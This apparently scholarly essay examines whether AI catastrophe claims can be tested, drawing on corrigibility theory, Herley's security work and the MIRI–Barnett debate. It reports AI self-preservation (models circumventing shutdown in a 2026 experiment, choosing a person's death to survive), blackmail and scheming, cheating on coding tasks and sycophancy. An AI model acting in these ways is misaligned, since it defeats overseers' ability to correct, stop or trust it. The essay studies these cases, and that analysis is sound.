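Carlsmith says that work on corrigibility influenced by Yudkowsky has concentrated too much on agents that maximise one consistent utility function over time. He thinks many researchers therefore ask the wrong question, namely why such an agent would allow its own shutdown when its utility function gives it a reason not to. His criticism is not about the omnipotence test.

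Yudkowsky defends the model by arguing that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start. He expects powerful AIs to avoid such losses, and so to behave as if they were maximising something consistent. Carlsmith is very sceptical. He says the theorems behind this argument don't include time, so they don't rule out an agent whose utility function changes from one moment to the next. How much an agent loses through inconsistency also matters. A person who wants to be more successful, for example, usually gains more from a public-speaking class than from making their preferences consistent.

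He would rather give an AI motives that apply to its actions. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise how many lies it tells, so it will refuse to lie now even if this leads it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then obey no further orders. In the worked example, it would leave the button alone because disabling it would be disobedient, whatever the other numbers are. It would also give up 0.1 for upkeep if instructed to.

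Thornley's theorem assumes indifference to tampering, so it does not cover such an agent. In 2015, Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it.

Long-range planning makes this harder, as Carlsmith admits. Many users will want an AI that can make them money over ten years, and a rule against breaking the law rules out some profitable plans. The AI will then favour plans that are nearly as profitable and don't quite count as illegal. If there are many ways to seize power, forbidding those that involve lying leaves all the others open to the AI.

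Designers also have to decide how much weight to give a rule. If the weight is too small, the AI will break the rule whenever it gains enough by doing so. If a rule against lying is absolute, for example, the AI may put avoiding even a tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie above everything else, and get nothing done. Carlsmith prefers a finite weight. But under the omnipotence test the possible gain may have no limit, and then no finite weight is enough unless designers also cap what the AI can gain from its task, as Nayebi does.

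Rules about an AI's actions do not automatically apply to the agents it builds, either. An AI that never lies could build one that does, unless its rules also forbid that, so a requirement about building other agents is still needed. Carlsmith thinks an AI that has learned not to resist shutdown would plausibly learn to follow this requirement too.

### Impossible, difficult or badly modelled

These results show that an agent will resist shutdown if it has a settled goal, cares only about outcomes and expects to achieve more by staying on. They don't show that a useful agent can't accept shutdown. The charge that researchers have made alignment impossible by definition is partly fair for that kind of agent, since its description already includes a motive to resist. But the description isn't arbitrary. Customers will pay for AIs that persistently pursue long-term results, and the more an AI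 does this, the better it fits the description.

Language models so far fit this design badly. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

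An agent with a fixed goal of its own would not change its behaviour so much because of one sentence in its instructions. This supports Carlsmith's view that designers can use rules about actions. Grok 4's results show how much depends on the weight a model gives those rules. No model in the experiment had much to gain by staying on, so the results don't indicate what a model would do with a ten-year project at stake.

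Designing such an agent is therefore better described as difficult than impossible. The designs by Soares and colleagues, Thornley and Nayebi each remove some motive for resistance, but they leave the agent with no reason to maintain its shutdown button, reduce its performance, or offer a guarantee that covers only very short-sighted agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) takes the stronger view that the theorems show nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, and recommends that regulators rely on permissions and external controls instead. That may be sensible for today's systems, but with a superintelligence, safety would depend on the kind of barrier that Yudkowsky expects to fail.

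## Security advice that no observation can refute

Computer security is largely about barriers against intelligent opponents, and it faces a complaint also made about the omnipotence test, that no possible observation would count against it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works out which security claims no observation could refute. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about advice such as password rules and does not discuss AI.

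### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If a thief guesses a password and empties a bank account, the password was clearly insecure. But a year without a theft doesn't show that a password is secure, because a thief could still guess it later. Herley mentions that he used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't show the password was secure.

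Security predictions are difficult to refute because they concern the future and have no deadline. The prediction "someone will guess this password" is confirmed if somebody guesses it, but it can't be shown to be false however long nobody does. If the prediction is that someone will guess it by the end of next year, people can check once that year is over.

Let X be the set of systems with some recommended property, such as a random password of more than 40 characters, and let Y be the set of systems that will never be breached. The property is sufficient for security if every system in X is also in Y, and necessary if every system in Y is also in X.

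A critic could refute the claim that long random passwords are sufficient by finding one that somebody has guessed, and many security researchers look for such cases. Refuting the claim that they are necessary would require a shorter password that nobody will ever guess. No observation can show that a password will never be guessed, so nobody can produce that counterexample.

This proof works for any property. For example, no observation can refute the claim that only passwords containing a semicolon are secure. Anyone who has found a sufficient condition for security can therefore claim that it is also necessary, with no risk that evidence will contradict them.

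### Why the list of precautions only grows

A new attack can show that a list of precautions is too short, and people then add to it, but no observation can show that the list is too long. As a result, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) writes in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes, or that a cipher have four more rounds of scrambling, than to argue against these measures.

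Mistakes can therefore last a long time. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley says security experts got a lot wrong about passwords and took decades to find out. His paper examines the usual rules that passwords should be long, contain certain characters, differ between accounts, change regularly and never be written down. He found no organisation that supported these rules with evidence of better outcomes. He concludes only that nobody was getting feedback on whether the rules worked, not that they are worthless.

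Wrongly believing that a precaution is necessary matters more when the precaution takes more effort. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key. If engineers wrongly believed it was the only possible method, they would mostly waste the one-time effort of analysing and installing it. When two billion people have to follow an unnecessary rule, they waste effort for as long as the rule lasts.

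People who can't follow every rule also need to know which ones matter most, and they can't learn that from unfalsifiable claims. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about how important each piece of advice was.

### Why definitions and proofs don't remove the problem

Herley examines a definition by the computer scientist F. B. Schneider that resembles the universal reading of the omnipotence test. Under this definition, a secure system must defend against "all possible attacks", including those the defender has never heard of. Anyone is free to use the word this way, but nothing follows about what will happen to anybody. The definition doesn't imply that users whose systems fail to meet it will suffer more thefts than users whose systems do, or that they will suffer any thefts at all.

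To get a prediction from the definition, we have to add the assumption that attackers will do whatever they can, as a textbook that Herley quotes does. Yudkowsky similarly needs to connect what an AI would do with unlimited power to what it will do with the power it has. He does this by arguing that an AI that prefers a terrible outcome may already be looking for a way to reach it. People can look for evidence for or against that claim, but the definition of the test doesn't provide any.

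Formal proofs of security also start from assumptions about the attacker. Some limit what the attacker can do, such as the assumption that nobody can factor a very large number in a reasonable time. If such an assumption is wrong, the first successful attack will reveal the mistake. Others give the attacker an ability, such as access to the file where a company stores its scrambled passwords. If this is too pessimistic, no observation will reveal it. Herley argues that any proof that a security measure is necessary depends on an unfalsifiable assumption about what attackers can do.

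Yudkowsky's test requires a design to be safe even if the AI could do anything. No AI will be omnipotent, but no observation could show that a design would have stayed safe forever if its designers had prepared for less. The bounded standard assumes a limit on the AI's capability, and an observation could refute that assumption. Herley would count this in the standard's favour. However, the assumption is refuted when an AI does something its designers thought it couldn't, and that could do far more harm than a similar mistake about a password, which loses somebody an account.

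### A hundred passwords

Herley's second result shows how a set of reasonable requirements can become impossible to meet. Staying in a house all night may be enough to protect it from burglars. But a person with two houses who believes that this is also *necessary* would have to stay in both all night, which is impossible.

The set of systems that meet a necessary condition contains all of Y, so a system can meet every necessary condition as long as Y has any members. The systems that meet a sufficient condition are only a part of Y, and several such parts may have no member in common. If people mistake these sufficient conditions for necessary ones and require them all, they may be demanding a system that can't exist.

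Password advice was one example. Suppose someone has 100 accounts and gives each a random 40-bit password, which is about as hard to guess as eight or nine random lower-case letters. The user must remember 100 × 40 = 4,000 random bits, and also which password belongs to which account. There are 100! ways to match them, which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The total is 4,525 bits, equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

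Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*, call this an impossible task for users. They propose choosing passwords to minimise the sum of losses and effort, instead of losses alone. In the slides for his talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley accepts that criminals exploit reused passwords and that using a different password for every account would stop them, but he denies that everyone should therefore do so. A defence that works against an attack guarantees safety from it, but people without the defence won't necessarily fall victim.

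However, a password manager can easily store a hundred strong passwords. The task was impossible only for users who had to memorize them. When a set of requirements seems impossible to meet, it is worth looking for an unstated one before giving up on the others.

One criticism of a safety demand is that it makes safety impossible by definition. In a precise version of this criticism, the people making the demand define a secure system as one that meets every condition on their list, but no such system exists. They may not notice this because they assume that whatever is necessary must be possible.

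Something similar could happen if a company decided that a safe AI must always obey its operator and never help anyone do harm. Each rule would prevent some accidents, but no AI can follow both when its operator orders something harmful. The company may not need both rules to be absolute, so this conflict doesn't show that safe AI is impossible. Similarly, if no useful agent can meet all five requirements for a shutdown button, perhaps a safe agent doesn't need to meet them all.

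The omnipotence test alone doesn't have this fault, since an AI that does nothing would pass. The demand could become impossible only if designers also require the AI to be useful. Herley's result doesn't settle whether it would then be impossible, because sufficient conditions may conflict but often don't.

### Claims about the omnipotence test

The discussion below extends Herley's argument to the omnipotence test, which he did not do. "Safe" here means that an AI will never cause a catastrophe.

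| Statement | What would refute it | Could anyone observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI that passes the test is safe | An AI that passes and then causes a catastrophe | Yes, if people agree beforehand how to tell whether an AI passes |
| Only an AI that passes is safe | An AI that fails the test but never causes a catastrophe | No |
| Every AI that fails will cause a serious accident within five years of its release | An AI that fails but has had no serious accident after five years | Yes, on the same condition |
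| Developers should treat a predicted failure of the test as a bug | Nothing, because it is an instruction | Does not apply |

If an AI that fails the test behaves well for ten years, a defender of the second statement can reply that ten years is not forever. The five-year version rules out this reply, but it is a much stronger claim, and Yudkowsky makes no such claim when he sets out the test.

Yudkowsky's own wording is closest to the last row, because he calls the bug rule a "policy proposal". A rule of this kind is neither true nor false, so anyone who calls it unfalsifiable is mistaking it for a prediction. The same is true of a speed limit, but the council that sets the limit presumably believes that it will prevent deaths, and that belief could be wrong. Herley is impatient with people who answer criticism by relabelling their claims as suggestions or best practices. He says this amounts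 to making no claim, which leaves the advice without a justification.

The claim that developers *need* Yudkowsky's rule is a prediction about what will happen without it. Paul, a commenter on Yudkowsky's page, made much the same point when he said the case for designing around large gaps between subsystems rested on "an empirical claim". One possible reply is that if a design fails with a large enough gap, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. Paul did not find this very compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be. Such a limit is the kind of stated condition Herley asks for, because somebody can measure the gap and find that Paul's limit was wrong.

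In reply, another participant asked Paul to state the background assumption that would make such an AI safe. Each side was asking the other to justify itself. Herley complains that unfalsifiable claims reverse the burden of proof, because people treat a measure as necessary until somebody shows otherwise, which nobody can do. That complaint is fair for password rules, but many people would still put the burden on the builder of a machine that might cause a catastrophe.

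Part of Yudkowsky's case can be tested. If failure under omnipotence does expose a more general flaw, AIs judged likely to fail that way should also misbehave more often in ordinary trials. Researchers could inspect a hundred software agents and record which ones they expect to fail under omnipotence. They could then give every agent a permission it isn't supposed to have, such as the power to delete other people's files, and count how many in each group use it. If the two groups used it equally often in a large enough trial, and the agents didn't know it was a trial, the argument would be much weaker for agents of that kind, though it might still hold for more capable ones.

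### Who can tell whether an AI has passed?

Nobody can make an AI omnipotent and watch what it does, so nobody can observe an AI passing the test. This makes even the refutable claim, that every AI that passes is safe, harder to refute. If an AI caused a catastrophe after everyone believed it had passed, a defender of the claim could say that it never had.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the familiar example that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Nobody can refute this claim until someone defines a true Scotsman. A defender of the omnipotence test can avoid the problem by saying in advance who will inspect the AI, what they will look for and what result counts as a pass.

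A design can be tested by inspection because the test concerns predicted behaviour. An engineer who reads the plans for the pause-button design can see that it relies on people reacting in time, and can report a failure without switching anything on. Testers might also place an AI in a simulated world where it can bring about any outcome by choosing it. A terrible choice would be strong evidence of a fault, but a good choice would not prove the AI safe, because it might have recognised the simulation, or the simulation might have left out whatever would have led it to choose badly.

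Both methods have the asymmetry Herley describes, since they can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. We can also learn more from inspection about the arrangement around an AI than about a neural network's aims, which nobody can reliably work out from its billions of learned numbers.

The fail-safe reading is easier to check. A developer who claims that an AI always suspends itself when it gains an unapproved ability can test the claim in a laboratory by giving the AI an ability too small to do any harm. A single failure to stop refutes the claim. Successful trials don't show that the AI would also stop after a much larger gain.

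### Learning from counterexamples

The demand for falsifiability usually rests on Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must risk being contradicted by observation. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym object that common complaints about security research rest on an older philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. A summary on the blog Bentham's Gaze adds that security work already looks much like other sciences. Herley and van Oorschot admit that it isn't always clear whether a claim is falsifiable, and Popper once called Darwinism untestable but later took it back.

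Herley's argument mostly survives this objection. He says he doesn't need to take a side on what counts as science, because his concern is practical. If a claim is wrong and nothing can reveal the error, people will keep acting on it.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts that nobody can guarantee security and suggests using counterexamples to make progress. He takes the idea from Popper and from Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through attempts to refute them. Engineers prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions, then invite people to attack the real system. When an attack succeeds, they find out which assumption or definition allowed it, fix both it and the system, and start again.

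One of his examples is the verified kernel seL4, whose confidentiality proof leaves out timing. Researchers later discovered Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. Another is a tool for cropping pictures that Google introduced on Android phones in 2018. Nobody had thought to require that the tool delete the part a user cut off, and five years later researchers found that this part, which might show a credit card number, was still in the file.

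Böhme's method corrects claims that a set of measures is sufficient. It is much less useful for showing that a measure is unnecessary, so the list of measures can still grow. As a partial remedy, a commenter on Schneier's post suggests dropping a measure if a new system provably does everything the old one did. For example, a programming language that checks every access to memory makes some separate checks redundant. We can deduce this from how the two systems work, without having to observe that anything is secure.

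Developers can use Böhme's method on an AI when the counterexamples are survivable. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice, or a model finds a loophole in its training reward, the developers can study what happened and change both the model and how they check it. The method, like LeCun's test flights, is no help if nobody survives the first failure. There is a separate dispute about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of such a catastrophe is testable.

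Böhme also says we must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. By Herley's reasoning, no observation could refute this, since nobody can show that a large system has none. But Böhme uses the assumption as a reason to keep looking for flaws, and the search produces plenty of observations. Designers can use the omnipotence test in the same way, to find faults.

### Putting a date or a price on a claim

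Another answer to Herley is to make a limited claim. A company might say that no attacker with a budget below a million dollars will break into its system this year. An attacker who broke in this year on a smaller budget would prove the claim wrong.

Böhme suggests measuring this with bug bounties, rewards that companies offer for reporting security flaws. If a large bounty goes unclaimed, finding a flaw is probably difficult, though someone who knows of one may hope to sell it for more elsewhere. Brokers who buy such flaws also publish their prices. From 2019 they offered about 2.5 to 3 million dollars for a complete method of taking over an Android phone or iPhone, and one later announced 20 million. A director of security research at Google welcomed the higher price as a sign that attacks were getting harder.

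A developer can make the same kind of claim about people who try to misuse an AI. The researchers who attacked KataGo, for example, reported how much computing their attack used. Others can use that figure to compare defences and to look for an attack that needs less computing.

When the possible attacker is an AI more capable than any that exists, nobody can offer it a reward for breaking a barrier. A high price for human attackers may be poor evidence of how hard the same barrier would be for a superintelligence to break. Resource limits also have no place in the omnipotence test, because an omnipotent AI needs no resources. This answer therefore supports the bounded standard, and people have to renew the claim each time AIs become more capable.

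### Comparing degrees of safety

Schneier calls Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agrees that nobody can declare a system secure, but thinks people can still compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this is often "more of an art than a science". On this view, a measure is worth having if it improves security enough to justify its cost, even if it isn't necessary.

Herley had already found that claims of improved security can be unfalsifiable too. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than those on a ship without them until one of the ships sinks. Attackers may ignore a weakness for years because they have an easier way in. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence had any effect. In each case, someone who observes no benefit can't conclude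 that there is none.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The claim that lifeboats save lives when a ship sinks can be refuted, and a shipping company can partly test it with drills. AI developers can treat fallback measures the same way. Two companies, one with an air gap and one without, may have identical safety records for years, but the difference may show in an afternoon if each instructs a test agent to try to get a message out. The test shows how the air gap performs against that agent at its current capability.

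Comparison is least useful for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no outcomes to compare and, as with airliners, testing can't measure very rare failures. People then have to weigh the harm from two possible mistakes. If developers adopt Yudkowsky's whitelist for plans and don't need it, users will spend years approving harmless requests, and no one will ever find out that the effort was wasted. Leaving the whitelist out when it is needed could cause a catastrophe.

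The same reasoning would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster, so it doesn't settle the matter in favour of the whitelist. In a comment on Schneier's post, Herley warned that it is hard to make progress if, whenever no benefit is found, people can say the measure is necessary "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". An omnipotent AI is the most extreme case of such an attacker. Someone who argues from the size of the possible loss therefore also has to say how likely the loss is, and the omnipotence test deliberately omits that estimate.

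## The dispute over whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

The omnipotence test leaves out how likely a catastrophe is, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have been blunt about that elsewhere. In 2024, MIRI announced how it would put its case to the public, and Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded an AI company, replied online. He believed several people at MIRI saw a greater than 80 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century unless the whole world paused its development, while he put the chance below 20 per cent.

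Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be so confident of catastrophe should be able to predict something about the years before it that other people don't already expect. Others could then check whether the prediction came true. Because MIRI made so few such predictions, he thought its theory looked unfalsifiable.

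When a forecaster with views close to MIRI's asked whether the complaint applied to him too, Barnett said it didn't, because the forecaster had published detailed predictions about the next several years.

### Knowing the end but not the middle

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's defence is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict. Others in the discussion offered counterexamples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. Similarly, someone who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

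Barnett accepted that such cases exist but didn't think AI was one of them. A chess game has two players, and both know what winning means. He asked why we should imagine all of humanity on one side and all AIs on the other, whether the AIs would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just owning more than we do.

Another participant pointed out that good long-range forecasts usually imply something about what will happen in the meantime. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it before then, even if she can't say what colour it is. People who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070.

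The atom fits this pattern too. Physicists know its half-life because they have watched many atoms of the same kind, and about half of them decay in the first minute. Nobody has watched a superintelligence, so confidence about what one would do has to come from something other than observation.

Some of the confidence in these predictions comes from argument, just as mathematicians become surer of things without observing anything new. One participant in the discussion said he had grown more pessimistic partly because he could see flaws in other people's hopes for alignment. He therefore predicted that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. That prediction could fail, but people who expect AI to go well without such a theory could make it too.

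### Six kinds of bad behaviour

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs built with anything like present methods will develop strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) applied Barnett's earlier criticism to the book. The three run Mechanize, a company working to automate labour with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't determine whether they are right.

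Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that would precede a hostile superintelligence. They don't ask the two to build one. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will go wrong, the critics found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no experiments.

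The nearest thing they found to an empirical case was in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident there:

- Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
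- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these incidents are what we should expect if AIs have "alien drives", and not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They concede that the behaviour is harmful but say that it is rare, as it is among people. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar.

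A commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He argues that a person would not have reacted as Grok did in its outburst. The instruction that allegedly caused it only told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and almost no ordinary human would respond to that by playing Hitler. He also describes a persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, which was obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit. He calls this an alien drive that nobody can easily explain.

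The essay gives no test to distinguish alien drives from human ones. A model trained on human writing will mostly do things that some human has done or imagined, so almost any behaviour can pass as human. If blackmail, flattery and kindness all fit the theory that AIs have human drives, that theory is hard to refute. The theory that AIs have alien drives is also hard to refute if an obsession with spirals counts as alien only after someone has noticed it.

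Showing that an AI's drives are human would not show that they are safe, either. One reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called alien preferences a red herring because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably through selfishness. Another reader replied that alien preferences are central to the book's argument, so critics may fairly attack them.

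### The colleague with the cookies

Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that did not come up in training, and companies keep giving the models new tools. Barnett and colleagues say that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, though they think the book's theory would most naturally predict such plotting.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that companies can make chatbots behave pretty well for most users. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, another page of the supplement, they say the question is which mechanisms produce that behaviour and what those mechanisms would lead a superintelligence to pursue. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice.

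They also discount what chatbots say about themselves, because companies trained the chatbots to say it. Their example in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* is ChatGPT, which will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage such delusions itself.

Barnett and colleagues answer that, without specific evidence, the idea that today's AIs are hiding murderous plans is implausible. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead someone to share food, and perhaps most of them aren't generous, but they argue that the suspicion is still implausible without some specific sign that she wants to kill her co-workers.

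The story works because we already know a lot about colleagues. Many have brought in cookies, and hardly any were poisoners. We don't have a comparable record for superintelligent AIs. A chatbot is also more like a candidate at a job interview, whose friendliness is weaker evidence because it helps him get the job. It is still some evidence, and interviewers are right to prefer friendly candidates.

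S.K. replies that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that wanted to kill everyone would gain nothing by trying. That explains why nobody has seen an attempt. But it also means the absence of attempts can't count against the theory until an AI is strong enough to succeed, which is what Barnett objects to.

### Counting the good cases as well

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky much more than the founders of Mechanize do, and he finds it plausible that AIs trained with current methods have strange motives. But he complains that people who worry about alignment often treat an incident like that of Sydney, the unstable early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating the scarcity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He accepts that people can say they learn nothing from either and mention the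 incidents only as illustrations, but he thinks anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

Probability theory supports him. Suppose someone gives the theory of alien drives a probability of 0.5. She thinks a new model will misbehave seriously in its first year with probability 0.9 if the theory is true, and 0.6 if it is false. Bayes' rule gives her new probability if the model misbehaves:

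0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

If the model behaves well, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

Before the year begins, she gives misbehaviour a probability of 0.75. Her average future belief is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is what she believes now. If she moved to 0.6 after misbehaviour but stayed at 0.5 after good behaviour, the average would be 0.575. She would then expect the evidence to make her more pessimistic on average, so she should already be more pessimistic.

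In this example good behaviour moves her estimate three times as far as bad behaviour does, but the reverse can also happen. If misbehaviour has a probability of only 0.3 under the theory and 0.1 otherwise, seeing it raises her probability for the theory from 0.5 to 0.75, while not seeing it lowers that probability only to about 0.44. So a pessimist can consistently say that bad cases teach us a lot and good cases little, but only if serious misbehaviour was unlikely even on the pessimist's own theory. That condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the theory predicts such incidents.

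The strength of the evidence also depends on how we describe the observation. So many people use chatbots that at least one scandal was nearly certain, whatever motives AIs have. If its probability was 0.99 under the theory and 0.97 otherwise, seeing it raises the theory's probability from 0.5 to only 0.505. A list of six incidents is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how often models had the chance to misbehave and didn't.

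The supplement is open to Carlsmith's complaint in at least one place. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a helpful AI and one with odder drives would both act helpful in typical cases, so we have to look at edge cases, which they find worrying. But some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful, which is an edge case that went well. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they reply that this "isn't strong evidence" of real concern for harmlessness, because an AI that cared about some brittle substitute would resist too. That is a fair point about this case, but readers can reasonably ask for the same caution in interpreting blackmail in a scenario that researchers designed.

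### Evolution and theology

If chatbots' behaviour can't settle the matter, other evidence is needed, and the book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet we eat ice cream and use birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way, producing preferences that stop matching the intended ones once the AI has new options.

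Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a person knows. Training adjusts every number in a neural network directly, so it is more like human learning than natural selection. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers' control is less precise than this suggests. Developers can adjust every number in the model, but they do it through a simple score and a standard update rule, and such a rule would easily fit into DNA. S.K. points out that people have extramarital sex even where their upbringing condemned it. Both are good replies, though I think Carlsmith has a better argument against the analogy. Evolution couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they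 had no concept of it, whereas AIs learn very early what honesty and helpfulness mean. Knowing what honesty means doesn't make an AI honest, as he says, but it makes honesty more likely to become one of its motives.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's whole method has more in common with theology than with science. They say the pair theorise at length about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", support the theories with abstract reasoning and parables, and conclude that the end of the world is coming. They wouldn't call a belief theological just for being wrong, and they don't apply the word to belief in a flat Earth, because that at least starts from something people can see.

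They are attacking the book and do not mention the omnipotence test, though the test's all-powerful AI fits their description even better. But the comparison weakens the book more, because the book's conclusion is a forecast and the test doesn't predict that such an AI will exist.

Several readers thought the essay demanded too much. One called it silly to answer a logical argument about future systems with "there's no empirical evidence". He argued that if he can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a far more capable one will. That justifies worry, but not the near-certainty of the book's title. Lawfare's reviewer makes a milder criticism, calling the central thesis "unproven". He says the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system,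 and he doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle any of these questions.

### Does the charge cut both ways?

In the discussion that followed Barnett's 2024 complaint, one participant argued that calling a theory unfalsifiable means that it makes the same predictions as some rival, at least up to a certain date, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will arrive but not kill everyone" predict the same things until it is too late, that is unfortunate for us, but it gives no reason to prefer either theory.

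In a related discussion he imagined people arguing in a burning room. Someone who predicted that the fire would spread has so far been more accurate than people who thought it would go out, but no more accurate than someone who also expected it to spread and thinks everybody will be fine. On this view, pessimists about AI have already predicted better than those who thought general AI wouldn't come in our lifetimes, but no better than those who expected it and weren't afraid.

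An opponent replied that falsifiability, in the ordinary sense of the word, isn't symmetric. The opponent compared the claim that Jesus will come again with the claim that he won't. If he comes tomorrow, the second claim is refuted, but if he doesn't, neither is, because believers can go on waiting. The defender of symmetry answered that each day without his return is still slight evidence against the believers' claim.

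A numerical example shows that the two positions are compatible. Suppose the believers think the return has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day. Someone who gives their theory a probability of 0.5 and sees ten years pass without the return should lower that probability to about 0.499. If the return happened, she would raise it almost to 1. As the first participant said, whatever lowers the probability of one theory raises the probability of the other by the same amount. But the return would settle the question at once, while its absence would take thousands of years to make much difference, which is the asymmetry his opponent had in mind.

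People could refute the claim in the book's title, but only by building a superintelligence with present methods and surviving, which means taking the risk the book warns against. If the claim is true, nobody will survive the test to record the result. Like Herley's predictions about passwords, the claim also needs a deadline. None of this answers Barnett, who wants to know what the theory predicts will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

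The defender of symmetry still thought "unfalsifiable" was a useful criticism of people. He contrasted fortune-tellers, who avoid saying anything their customers don't already expect, with good forecasters, who look for disagreements they can bet on. He thought MIRI did better at this than most people who write about AI, but worse than some who share its fears.

### What would have shocked Yudkowsky

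Some of MIRI's critics say it made predictions that failed, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it made none. One participant in the 2024 discussion recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small team to write a self-improving program, mocked neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. Barnett and colleagues say that he and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily companies could make them friendly. They complain that the main conclusion never changed when such expectations failed.

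At least once, Yudkowsky said in advance what would surprise him. In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan published replies to four of Yudkowsky's statements about AI and wished that Yudkowsky had included a probability and a time frame. In the comments, Yudkowsky refused to name a year for human-level AI, though he said he seemed to be planning for something between 8 and 40 years away. He added that, "in terms of falsifiability", he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed a no-holds-barred Turing test, covering every human ability that a one-hour conversation can reveal, and life as we know it was still going on two years later.

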